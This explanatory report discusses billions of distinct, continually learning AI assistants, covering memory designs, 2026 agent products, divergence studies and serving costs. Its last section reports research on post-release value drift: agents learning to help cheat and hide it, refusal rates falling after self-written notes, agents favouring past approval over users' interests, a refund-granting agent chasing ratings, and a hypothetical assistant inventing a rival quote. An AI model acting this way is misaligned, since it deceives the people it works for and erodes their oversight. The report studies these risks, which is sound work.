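# The social and political risks of billions of distinct, continually learning AIs

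## The future in question and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI learns continually when its experiences after release keep changing how it behaves. With most AI assistants so far, a company has trained one version and served it unchanged to everybody until the next was ready. In the future discussed here, billions of AIs would each keep learning from their own users and work, and would come to differ in what they know and how they act. Such a world could have social and political problems that a world with a few identical AIs would not.

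Suppose two people sign up for the same AI assistant on the same day. One is a wildlife photographer who travels a lot, and the other runs a small restaurant and mostly wants help with suppliers, staff rotas and a difficult landlord. If their assistants were swapped after the first day, neither owner would notice. After a year, both would notice within minutes. If asked about a cheap flight with a tight connection, the photographer's assistant would advise against it because it has notes on two trips that ended with a delayed camera bag, while the restaurateur's would look at the price and recommend booking. The assistants would also handle email differently, in ways that nobody at the company that made them chose. The photographer's would turn down every meeting before ten in the morning, and the restaurateur's would haggle because its owner kept approving it.

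A small version of this already exists. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement about memory in ChatGPT, gives two answers to one request for help planning a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the usual itinerary of Marina Bay, Chinatown and dinner at a hawker centre. With memory of a user's past chats, it suggests a bird park and the Night Safari, sets aside midday for a break in air conditioning, and advises against busy food stalls because the user dislikes cramped seating. OpenAI picked the example to promote a feature, so it is flattering, but it does show that memory can change ChatGPT's answer to the same request.

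Billions of distinct, continually learning AIs would raise three worries. First, people may lose the facts, sources and expectations they used to share if they each get their facts and advice from an AI shaped by their own past. Second, social norms (rules that people follow because they expect others to follow them and to disapprove of those who do not) may weaken when AIs with different acquired habits handle many of people's dealings with each other. Third, human oversight, meaning people's ability to know what an AI does, judge it, and correct or stop it, may fail when each AI has changed from the version its developer tested.

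No founding text seems to address AIs that are at once numerous, distinct and continually learning. The concern is spread across research on continual learning, studies of personalisation, and work on what happens when many AI agents interact. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, claimed that nobody had seriously faced what solving continual learning would mean for society. That is a journalist's sweeping judgement, but the reporting gives it some support. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, chuckled at the question and replied that researchers keep pushing and that politicians may have to deal with the consequences.

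### One model, many instances

A neural network consists of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network does something useful. The result is called a model. Companies normally freeze a model's weights when they release it, so nothing a user types changes them.

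People usually use a model through a system that gives it an interface, tools and often somewhere to keep notes. An instance is one running copy of the model in such a system, with its own history. Its conversations are divided into sessions, and within a session the model works from a context window, which is the text it can take into account at once. Memory is whatever carries over from one session to the next. In today's assistants, this is usually stored text. Transformer points out, for example, that Anthropic's assistant Claude can look up facts about a user in a separate database without any change to its weights.

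Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, give this a compact form. Write $z_{s,t}$ for everything an instance carries after turn $t$ of session $s$: earlier messages, saved notes, the weights themselves. Its reply to an input $x$ is then a draw from a probability distribution

$$p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x).$$

A frozen model's state never changes, so $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ and the distribution depends only on $x$. It is the same for every user and on every date. Two copies of a frozen model may still word an answer differently, but only because each samples at random from the same distribution. Instances become distinct in the sense used here when their distributions differ for the same $x$.

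### Four levels, from frozen to weight-based

The same paper classifies systems by where a change is stored and how long it lasts. The lowest level is the frozen system, which treats every query as its first. A basic translation box on a website is a fair example, since it treats the hundredth sentence the same way as the first, no matter who typed the earlier ones.

In-context learning happens within a single chat. If a user mentions a nut allergy at the start of a chat, the AI will leave nuts out of the recipes in that chat, but it won't carry the information into a new one. Pacchiardi and colleagues count this as continual learning. It is a marginal case for the worries above, because the difference between two instances disappears when their sessions end. But an instance whose session never ends has something close to a lasting memory, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record that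 in November 2025 the company began summarising the earlier messages of long chats so that most conversations could continue without limit.

With storage-based learning, the system writes the user's allergy into a file outside the model and reads it again next month. The weights still do not change. Claude's memory, for example, consists of separate files, one per topic, that Claude updates during a conversation and the user can read, edit or delete, according to Digital Trends' *Claude now remembers what you told it, wherever you use it*. ChatGPT has moved further from simple note-taking. Its first memory feature, in April 2024, mostly saved what users told it to save. A year later OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and builds its own picture of the user, and the 2026 version relies on that process much more. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists files and connected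 apps such as Gmail among the possible sources.

Text that a person can open and correct is a strong safeguard compared with the alternative. But Caswell notes in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that the profile includes ChatGPT's inferences, and that by OpenAI's own account the summary page may not show all of it. A wrong inference that affects every later answer is much harder for a user to catch than a wrong fact.

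Weight-based learning (the paper's term is "parameter-based") changes the network itself. For example, after months of corrections, an assistant that drafts someone's letters might write the way that person does, without any stored note about their style that could be deleted. The closest familiar comparison may be the social media feed, which Transformer describes as "kind of" an existing AI that learns continuously from its users.

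A system can combine these levels. A company can also run storage-based or weight-based learning separately for each user, or pool everyone's experience into a single shared model. Only separate learning could produce billions of distinct AIs, because pooling produces one AI that changes over time. Pacchiardi and colleagues also leave out new versions from the developer and one-off fine-tuning (extra training that a user requests), on the grounds that neither is an automatic and continuing response to experience.

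### Products in late 2026

Several large companies released personal agents during 2026. A personal agent remembers one user and acts for that user across apps and websites. Some apps and websites have already blocked such agents. According to Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts*, unlike chatbots, these agents can start work on a schedule or a trigger, carry out the task themselves, and build a long-term profile of the user.

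Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and the market research firm Sensor Tower soon counted more than 2.5 million downloads. Each user's Muse runs on its own isolated virtual machine in a data centre, so the separation between instances is already partly built into the infrastructure. OpenAI followed on 29 September with agents called dots. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), dots were at first available only to adults on the more expensive Pro and Business plans, excluding Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that a dot keeps its context when the user moves between channels, such as from ChatGPT to the workplace chat app Slack. Since late October, some American users have also been able to text their dots, which draw on the same memory.

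Anthropic's Claude Duet is less widely available than its rivals. It opened on 21 October as a research preview, and CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* describes a waiting list for paying subscribers in the United States. Anthropic had not listed a general release by 6 November. Duet starts with the memory the user has already built up in Claude, and ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) adds that a user can keep separate channels for separate topics, all drawing on that memory. Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, is in public beta. Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* lists the services that Google's Gemini Spark can reach (Gmail, Drive, Calendar and others) and describes how it keeps working while the user's device is off, but gives no detail on what Spark retains.

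None of this amounts to billions of agents, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters at the launch of dots to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", according to a Platformer report carried by Newsroom America, *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

Where these companies explain how their agents' memory works, they describe storage. OpenAI's claim that dots learn from feedback does not specify how. A search of news coverage up to mid-November 2026 found no widely released product whose weights change as an individual uses it, though one may exist. The nearest case is Trajectory, a startup founded by former Google and Apple researchers. According to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026), Trajectory adapts an openly available model to one client company, collects the cases in which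 it fails, and periodically retrains it on them. For Decagon, which makes customer-service assistants, those cases are conversations that the AI had to hand to a human. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*, citing TechCrunch, lists the legal AI company Harvey among Trajectory's clients and reports that Trajectory is opening its platform to the public.

In this case, use changes the model's weights, but the change happens at the level of the firm. Everyone who contacts a client's help desk gets the same retrained model, and people decide what counts as good performance. Michael Elabd, one of the founders, argues that this human involvement makes the approach safer than systems that improve themselves unaided. He has a product to sell, but the distinction between the two approaches is real.

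### Why the weights mostly stay put

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network does not keep French grammar in one place and tax law in another; the same weights serve both. In its simplest form, training on new material moves the weights $\theta$ by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new material and $\eta$ is the size of the step. Nothing in the rule refers to the old material. A step that improves the tax law can therefore wreck the grammar, and the training process will not register the damage. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Transformer reports that it persists in large language models, with some evidence that bigger ones forget more.

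Developers can prevent forgetting by retraining on all the old and new data together, but this is expensive and sometimes impossible. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict maintenance needs at Bosch, where 25 product configurations arrived over five years and the machines generated too much sensor data to keep it all. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning and the other baselines, continual learning methods predicted better and cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent. So forgetting is manageable in at least some narrow settings. But engineers can check whether a maintenance model still does its one kind of job, whereas a personal assistant has thousands of jobs, most of which have no test.

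A cheaper workaround is the adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train on top of a frozen base model. Transformer compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook and says it is about the size of one short phone video, small enough that giving each user one is conceivable. Adapters can handle modest changes but struggle with large ones. Google researchers have gone further by changing the architecture. Their Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the core stays frozen. Their later Nested Learning approach gives a network fast layers that absorb new information and slow layers that stay stable. HOPE, the model they built with this approach, did well on several benchmarks but is tiny by current standards, at 1.3 billion weights or fewer, and Liu concluded that it probably just forgets a little less.

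Safety is another reason to keep weights frozen. If every thumbs-up changed the model, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and well-meaning users could gradually erase its safety training.

Companies want weight-based learning anyway, because models with frozen weights don't retain what they learn in use. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* makes the fullest case for it. It estimates that 30 to 50 percent of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users. That work does little to improve the model, even though it produces the most valuable information: what organisations need and which mistakes the AI tends to make. Many skills, such as building a business or winning an election, can't be practised a thousand times in a simulator. An AI also can't keep accumulating raw context forever. The podcast therefore argues that it has to compress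 what it learns into its weights, as people seem to do in their brains, and that the compression itself helps it generalise.

The same essay also presents the opposing view, that an AI might learn a job without any change to its weights. New employees often take six months to become useful, and if a context window could hold those six months, an AI might do the same learning within a single very long session. Whether learning requires new weights will determine how deeply instances can differ and how easily anyone can inspect or undo the differences. Instances could differ in either case, since the photographer's assistant and the restaurateur's could have diverged through their notes alone.

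## What makes one AI instance distinct, and whether there will be billions

The photographer's AI assistant and the restaurateur's run on the same model and differ only in the notes they have kept about their owners. Whether they count as two AIs or as one AI with two sets of notes depends on what "distinct" means. The worries about shared facts, norms and oversight all assume that instances differ, and they could differ in at least three ways.

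Two AI instances can be distinct in three ways. They can be separate running copies that are otherwise identical. They can hold different information, as when one has notes on delayed camera bags and the other on a difficult landlord. Or they can have different dispositions, meaning that they tend to act differently even on matters their notes don't mention. For example, one assistant might haggle over everything, including purchases its owner never discussed with it.

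Pacchiardi and colleagues draw almost the same line between information and disposition. They describe an instance by its behavioural profile, meaning its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as how readily it refuses a request). They leave factual knowledge out of the profile because a memorised billing record affects behaviour only in the few situations where someone's bill comes up. Different information changes the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z, x)$ from the previous section for only a few inputs $x$, while a different disposition changes it for a wide range of inputs. The boundary is therefore a matter of degree, which seems right, because an instance that has enough notes about haggling will become disposed to haggle.

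Running many separate copies of an AI does little by itself to justify the worries. If a billion copies of one frozen model are running, neighbours who ask about an election share a source, strangers can learn what to expect from it, and a developer who has tested one copy has tested them all. The problems in that world come from sameness, such as one mistake happening in a billion places at once. Once the copies hold different information, neighbours can get different accounts of the same event, and a tester can no longer see everything that shapes the answers. The worry about norms applies mostly when copies have different dispositions, because a norm depends on how agents treat people in general, whatever they know about their owners.

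### Hard cases

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compares two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on one programming task, with the randomness setting at zero. The runs were separate copies that did not otherwise differ. Their outputs matched for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), diverged at the 94th, and led to opposite outcomes. The worse result does not make that copy worse at programming, because neither copy kept anything from the experience and a rerun could reverse the result.

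Whether two copies with different notes are distinct depends on what the notes contain. Notes can carry dispositions as well as facts. A shoe size or a dentist's address is just information, but the line "never accept a first offer" changes how the instance behaves towards everybody. An extensive example is the *OpenLife* experiment (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), in which six AI agents ran for about twelve weeks with internet access and a budget. Each agent wrote its own files on how to act and who it took itself to be, and the system fed those files back to it whenever it woke. One way to find out where a difference between two instances lies is to swap their files. If an instance starts refusing first offers when it receives the other's file, and the other stops, the file was responsible for that behaviour.

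Suppose the restaurateur's assistant starts to behave oddly, and on Friday its owner restores Monday's backup. The restored copy starts in exactly the state the assistant was in on Monday. But the suppliers have since read the assistant's odd emails and the owner has become warier, so the copy will receive different inputs and develop differently. If the owner also keeps Friday's version running, there will be two instances that share a history up to Monday.

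The opposite case is an instance that keeps its notes and gets a new model. The benchmark in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) replaces the model inside a memory system at session 30 and checks at session 50 which stored facts the system has kept. An instance that kept every fact might still act differently, because the new model could use the same notes in other ways.

Some instances share one memory. G-Memory, one of four systems tested in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026), keeps a lasting record of what a team of agents has done and passes relevant entries to each agent when a new task arrives. The agents are separate copies and may see different entries at a given moment, but whatever one learns is available to the rest. For the risks this report covers, such a team is closer to one AI working in several places than to several AIs.

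*Cognitive Cells* (2026), a paper on populations of small models with identical weights, offers a way to count in cases like this. If the copies also receive identical inputs and no randomness enters, the whole population counts as one. In between, statisticians have a standard formula for how many independent estimates $N$ correlated ones are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho},$$

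where $\rho$ is the average correlation between them. When $\rho = 1$ the answer is one, and when $\rho = 0$ it is $N$. With 8 billion instances and a correlation of only 0.01, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 100. The formula is about answers to a common question, so it doesn't measure how differently two assistants would run two people's lives. But it does show how little the number of AIs reveals about the number of independent opinions among them.

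### How identical instances come apart

A learning instance begins in some state $z$, receives an input $x$, produces an output $y$, and gets feedback $r$ from its user or surroundings. In the picture that Pacchiardi and colleagues give, an update mechanism turns all of this into the next state:

$$z_{\text{next}} = U(z, x, y, r).$$

Two instances that start with the same $z$ and the same $U$ can still diverge, most obviously because their users send them different inputs. But even two instances with identical users can end up in different states, because the output $y$ also feeds into the update and the model picks $y$ partly at random. The output also affects the user's next input. A user who gets a curt reply may ask a curt question, which makes another curt reply more likely.

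Chance alone could make identical assistants diverge widely, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose an assistant starts with one note in favour of haggling and one against. Whenever a bill arrives, it picks a note at random and follows it. Its easy-going owner approves of whatever it does, so it adds another note of the same kind. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The share of notes in favour of haggling eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. If two identical assistants have identical owners of this kind, their shares will end up about 33 percentage points apart on average. Owners who held the same firm views would pull both assistants towards the same share, so divergence depends on how strongly feedback corrects the assistants as well as on how much their users differ.

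It is still unknown whether real systems behave like this. Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss two possibilities from dynamical systems theory. Tiny differences might grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. Or there might be attractors, stable patterns of behaviour that many different histories lead to. If there were only a few attractors, billions of histories could produce a handful of types of assistant, which would be much easier to oversee than billions of different ones.

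There is some evidence that small differences can grow in groups of AI agents. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) describes committees of agents that argue over three policy options. In a set-up where exact reruns gave identical results, rewording the scenario without changing its meaning made the discussions drift apart over the rounds and sometimes led to a different decision. These committees are very different from an assistant that spends a year with one owner, but the result shows that the effects of a small change can grow.

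*Entropy in Conversational AI* (2026) reports a twin study designed to separate the effects of history and chance. Some pairs of initially identical agents went through different histories, while the rest shared a history and differed only in random noise. Both kinds of twins diverged over 40 turns, but those with different histories diverged 1.87 times as much. The gap grew quickly at first and then levelled off. The study used only ten pairs per condition in a synthetic setting, and the paper states that this is too few to determine how precise the main figure is.

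In an older experiment, the agents' histories came from their own interactions. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024) put ten agents on a 50-by-50 grid, all running on the same small Llama 2 model. The agents started with no memories or personalities and differed only in name and position. At each step they could message nearby agents, write a summary of their situation, and move. Nine of the ten tested as the same Myers-Briggs personality type before the start, but after 100 steps the group had five types.

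Myers-Briggs types are weak evidence that the agents became distinct. The agents began close to the midpoint on three of the four scales, where a slight change in answers can change the type. The tenth agent apparently started with a different type just because it had a different name and position. The texts the agents wrote are better evidence. Their private summaries diverged in many directions, whereas their messages to each other clustered around a few topics. One agent made up three hashtags in the first step, and these spread to its neighbours.

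The *OpenLife* agents, which ran on much newer models, showed the same split. Masumori and colleagues converted the agents' writing into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together, and measured how distinct each agent's texts were from the others'. For unprompted writing, the score rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above its starting level. One agent wrote essays, another composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and a third made animations out of text characters. For the agents' conversations on Discord, a chat platform, the score stayed near zero throughout.

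This is limited evidence, because the six agents ran on four different families of models, the researchers kept changing the system while it ran, and there was no comparison group. In late April, they also removed an instruction that told the agents to have no goals of their own. The researchers say the score reflects the agents' concerns and actions, and does not establish a stable personality. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026), which reviews several experiments of this type, criticizes them for recording differentiation without isolating the mechanism behind it. Still, both experiments found that the agents varied in what they produced by themselves but said similar things to each other, so someone who judged them by their conversation would have underestimated how far they had diverged.

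### What keeps instances alike

Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast was the source of the case for weight-based learning described earlier, expects AIs to become more varied. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he counts fewer than five prominent AI minds today, all similar because their makers trained them on roughly the same data. Once AIs learn from different experiences, he thinks truly different AIs could emerge. This is plausible, but it considers only one force, and at least three others work against variety.

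The most basic reason AI instances may resemble each other is their shared starting point. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) put 100 open-ended questions to a wide range of models, 50 times each, and compared the embeddings of the answers. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in exactly the same direction, and answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's answers to one question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models overwhelmingly compared it to a river. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two models gave the same nine words, though both belonged to the Qwen family.

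Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found it weaker than it looked. Their main objection is that answers to unrelated questions are too easy a comparison. Any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic, a language and a rough length, so they will score far above 0.2 even if they have no idea in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues measured such pairs, like a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief, typical scores were 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs passed 0.8. Answers to the same question in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains. They also pointed out that nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be.

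A later paper, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), adds a human comparison. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, answers from different models 0.750, and answers from different people 0.657. Because the human figure comes from about three different authors, it is fairer to compare it with the figure for different models, which is still higher by about 0.09. Models also seem to share errors. Work reviewed in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than would be expected by chance.

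All of these tests used models with nothing in memory, so they don't show how a year of experience would change an instance. One result from Schaeffer and colleagues hints at what it might do. They reworded the request for a metaphor, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. A personal assistant's notes also reach the model as extra text in its prompt, so they might have a similar effect, weakening the shared model's habits without adding much that is new to it.

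A second force is pooling. Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024), in *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, review the ways in which separate AIs could share what they learn. In federated learning, which companies already use, each device computes a change $\Delta_i$ to the weights from its own data. It sends only that change to a central server, which combines the changes, typically by averaging them:

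$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i.$$

Everyone then receives the same new $\theta$, so the differences between their models disappear each round. A company could keep some differences by giving user $i$ the weights $\theta + \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is private to that user, but then only $\delta_i$ makes that user's AI distinct.

Soltoggio and colleagues would prefer a less centralised system, in which many units learn throughout their lives and get knowledge from one another when they need it, while each keeps information and habits of its own. They see this diversity as an advantage. If some units fail, the others still hold most of what the group knows, and one unit's mistake does less damage than a mistake in a central model that controls everything. However, they assume that the units share honestly and don't try to undermine each other, which is doubtful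 if the units work for rival owners.

Companies have a strong reason to pool what their models learn from users, since one user's corrections can then improve the product for all the others. Patel imagines a base model that changes daily based on millions of sessions. He admits that merging many separately trained sets of weights may be harder than updating one user's, but says this too will be solved in due time, without explaining how. If he is right, merging counts against his prediction of more diverse minds, because it would keep removing the differences between them.

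The third force is replacement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out in February 2026 that companies release a better model every few months. Anyone who has trained private changes into the old model's weights must then redo the training on the new one or stay a model behind. Notes are easier to carry over, because a new model can read an old file. As long as releases stay this frequent, they tend to erase differences in weights but leave differences in notes.

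### What a private AI costs to run

Whether there can be billions of distinct instances also depends on the cost of serving them. Each time a model produces a token, the chips have to fetch weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. When many people use the same weights, one fetch can serve them all, so companies process conversations together in batches. If a fetch costs $F$, the arithmetic for one user costs $c$, and $n$ users share the batch, each user's token costs roughly

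$$\frac{F}{n} + c.$$

When $n$ is large, each person's share of the fetch is very small. Someone with entirely private weights has $n = 1$, so their share is all of $F$.

Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it handles more than 2,400 sequences at once, and that a lone user with private weights might need 100 times as much computing power or more. DeepSeek V3 is a sparse model, meaning that it uses only some of its weights for each token. A lone user's chips can skip the rest, which is probably why the multiple is closer to 100 than to 2,400. These are rough estimates, accurate to an order of magnitude at best. A large company whose staff and agents generate thousands of sequences at once could run its own private weights efficiently. Patel concludes that the economics of private weights strongly favour big organisations.

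Notes avoid almost all of this penalty. They enter the model as text, so requests from the photographer and the restaurateur can run in the same batch on the same weights, and the only extra computation is reading each user's notes. Notes also avoid the cost of training. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, describes stored experience as a way to adapt without the prohibitive expense of frequent weight updates.

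Adapters escape most of it. For user $i$, a common kind adds the product of two thin grids of numbers, $B_i$ and $A_i$, to a much larger grid of shared weights $W$. For a signal $x$ passing through the network, the result is

$$(W + B_i A_i)\,x = Wx + B_i(A_i x).$$

The large term $Wx$ uses the same weights for every user, so the whole batch can still share one fetch of them. Only the small second term is specific to each user. Patel acknowledges that his argument applies only if the learning requires full weight updates and doesn't fit into adapters like these.

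As an illustration, suppose an adapter takes 100 megabytes, a full copy of a large model takes one terabyte, and each of 8 billion people has one instance. The adapters would take up 0.8 exabytes in total, and the full copies 8 zettabytes, ten thousand times as much. A megabyte of notes per person, about the length of a long novel, would take up 8 petabytes, a hundredth of what the adapters need. To run a batch serving 2,400 people with different adapters, the chips would have to fetch up to 240 gigabytes of private weights on top of the shared terabyte, about a quarter more. With full private copies, they would have to fetch up to 2,400 terabytes.

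All of this assumes that the AI runs in a data centre. A model on someone's own phone or laptop serves one person anyway, and its owner has already paid for the chip. Soltoggio and colleagues put their learning units on such devices for privacy and resilience. But the models would have to be much smaller, and the device would have to learn and answer at the same time. Researchers have only recently begun to measure what hardware this would need.

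For the next few years, the more distinct instances there are, the less deeply they are likely to differ. Billions of instances with private notes look affordable, and billions with adapters are at least conceivable. Wholly private weights would probably go first to organisations, of which there are far fewer.

### When, and whether notes will be enough

There is little expert opinion on timing, and it varies widely. A small 2026 survey of AI safety researchers received ten responses. Five of the seven people who answered the question gave less than a 50 percent chance that continual learners would be widespread within three years, and three of those gave less than 30 percent. But four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AIs, able to do the work of most full-time jobs or of jobs that earn over half the world's wages, would be continual learners. Answers to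 each of the three forecasting questions spanned 70 percentage points. The organisers called the survey fairly low-effort, and it had too few respondents to represent the views of AI safety researchers as a whole.

The survey's estimates also depend on its definition of effective continual learners, which keep updating, pick up new abilities efficiently and don't forget old ones. ChatGPT's memory hardly meets that standard, but it is enough to make two people's assistants hold different information. One respondent put the chance at 40 percent but would have said 65 percent if working prototypes had counted, because cost, reliability or security might keep them from spreading.

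Individual forecasts disagree just as much. In June 2025, Patel gave 2032 as his median date for an AI that learns any office job on the spot as easily as a person does, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of one by the end of 2028. That October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, listed continual learning among several problems that would take about a decade to solve. In December, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. If he meant widely available assistants whose weights change, nothing released by mid-November 2026 matched his forecast.

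Mowshowitz and the policy writer Dean Ball think that AIs may not need changing weights to learn continually. Mowshowitz expects notes, written skills and context to solve most of the problem well enough. Ball changed his mind after working with coding agents in early 2026. He described how Claude Opus 4.6 would look through his older projects, find that a dataset had once needed an awkward preparatory step, and plan for it in a new project. By reading files, the model picked up the sort of thing an engineer would learn over months on the job.

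Patel replies with an analogy. A student who has never touched a saxophone plays for one lesson, writes down what she learned and leaves. The next beginner reads the notes, plays, and adds to them. However many students do this, the notes will never let a beginner play well at the first attempt. The analogy works for skills that people cannot put into words. It works less well for a model that already has the skill and only has to learn its owner's preferences. Much of what a personal assistant needs to learn about its owner is preferences of this kind, and for that purpose Mowshowitz and Ball are probably right. But a firm that wants an AI to master its trade may well need what Patel describes.

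## How an instance's behaviour and values change after release

Suppose the restaurateur's assistant deals with the same fish supplier for a year. In the first month it learns a fact, that he drops his prices on Mondays, which only matters when someone is ordering fish. By spring it has gained a skill. It gets better deals than it could have in January by collecting two rival quotes before it writes to him and opening with an offer that leaves room to compromise. By summer it has a habit of answering every bill with a counteroffer, even one from a plumber who came out on a Sunday. Its values change if it starts to pursue low prices regardless of what its owner would think, and invents a rival quote to get one.

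A habit and a value can look the same from the outside. An assistant might haggle with a plumber out of habit or because it values a low price. One way to tell which is for the owner to forbid the haggling. If the assistant simply pays from then on, it had a habit. If it pays this bill but then books a cheaper plumber who has no insurance, it is still pursuing the low price. A value in this sense is something an instance keeps pursuing by new means when someone blocks the old ones, whether or not the instance feels anything.

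The propensities that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe include both habits and values. Grouping them makes sense for a tester, who sees only behaviour. But the difference matters to an owner, who can usually correct a habit with one instruction, while a changed value might persist despite the instruction.

Facts can also turn into habits without anyone intending it. An assistant that accumulates notes has to condense them now and then, and each summary loses some detail. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a stored preference whose strength shifts with repeated summarising. "Likes to negotiate on big fish orders" might become "likes to negotiate", and later "always negotiate".

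*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, from a 2026 sequence on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, describes three ways an agent's values could change after release. The agent could learn new values from whatever its job rewards, arrive at them by reflecting on its goals, or pick them up from other instances.

### Learning from whatever the job rewards

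Before release, a developer chooses the situations that a model trains on, and can remove those that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good conduct. After release, an agent that learns from its work trains on whatever work arrives, and nobody has selected that work with the agent's values in mind. Training reinforces whatever earns approval, so the agent gradually becomes one that scores well at its job. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this with people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. It also cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding the usual signs of AI writing. The student would be very pleased with such an agent, even though it has learned to help someone cheat and to hide the cheating.

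What an agent learns in one job may also affect how it behaves elsewhere. In the best-known example, called emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code, and the models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a less harmful case, in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it bring up goblins more often. In both cases, developers or researchers deliberately changed the model's weights, so neither shows an agent drifting by itself. But both show how hard it is to predict what else training will change.

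Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether an agent's own experience could do similar damage. In one experiment, which changed only the agent's notes, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then put those strategies in its prompt and asked it for harmful code. It refused 54.4 percent of the requests, down from 99.4 percent before it had any notes, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The comparison was with an agent that had no notes, so it's unclear how much of the fall in refusals came from the content of the strategies. Any long text about getting code to work might have had some of the same effect.

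A second experiment tested how agents use notes about what pleased people in the past. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of earlier actions and the feedback on them. In one medical case, the history described patients who had been happy with reassurance. The next patient had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Across seven leading models, an average of about 72 percent of responses favoured what had worked before over the interests of the user or the business, compared with none when the histories were left out. The researchers made up these histories, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary use would produce such misleading ones.

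They also let a customer-service agent build up its own history over 100 simulated conversations, and checked it every ten rounds with ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable at first but collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, it had just received a high rating from a customer after granting an unreasonable refund, and this single case led it to associate refunds with good ratings from then on. This may be only a habit, since nobody tested whether the agent would look for other ways to please customers if refunds were forbidden.

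Even accurate notes about a user can lead an AI to make worse choices. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models notes about a user's personality, such as thrift or impatience. The models then had to choose settings for other software in tasks where those traits should have made no difference. For instance, a restaurateur's care over fish prices shouldn't lead the assistant to choose the cheapest backup for the tax records. The models chose worse settings at rates of 38% to 83% with these notes, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral notes. The researchers repeatedly refined their 105 scenarios as a stress test, so everyday rates are probably lower.

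Shao and colleagues also examined changes to weights. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding tasks and trains on its attempts to solve them. Every model they tested became less safe after this self-training, even when the invented tasks contained nothing openly harmful. The Absolute-Zero models started as base models, which developers have not yet trained to behave as assistants, so they had little safety training to lose. But a model built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had been through ordinary assistant training, also became less safe. A computer-using agent that had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites began to carry out the instructions and click the links after training on its own failures.

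Safety declined steadily over 200 steps of Absolute-Zero training, whereas the refund agent changed suddenly. If other systems show the same contrast, months of good behaviour give an owner less reason for confidence in an assistant that learns through notes, because one unusual week could still change it.

### Reflecting on goals

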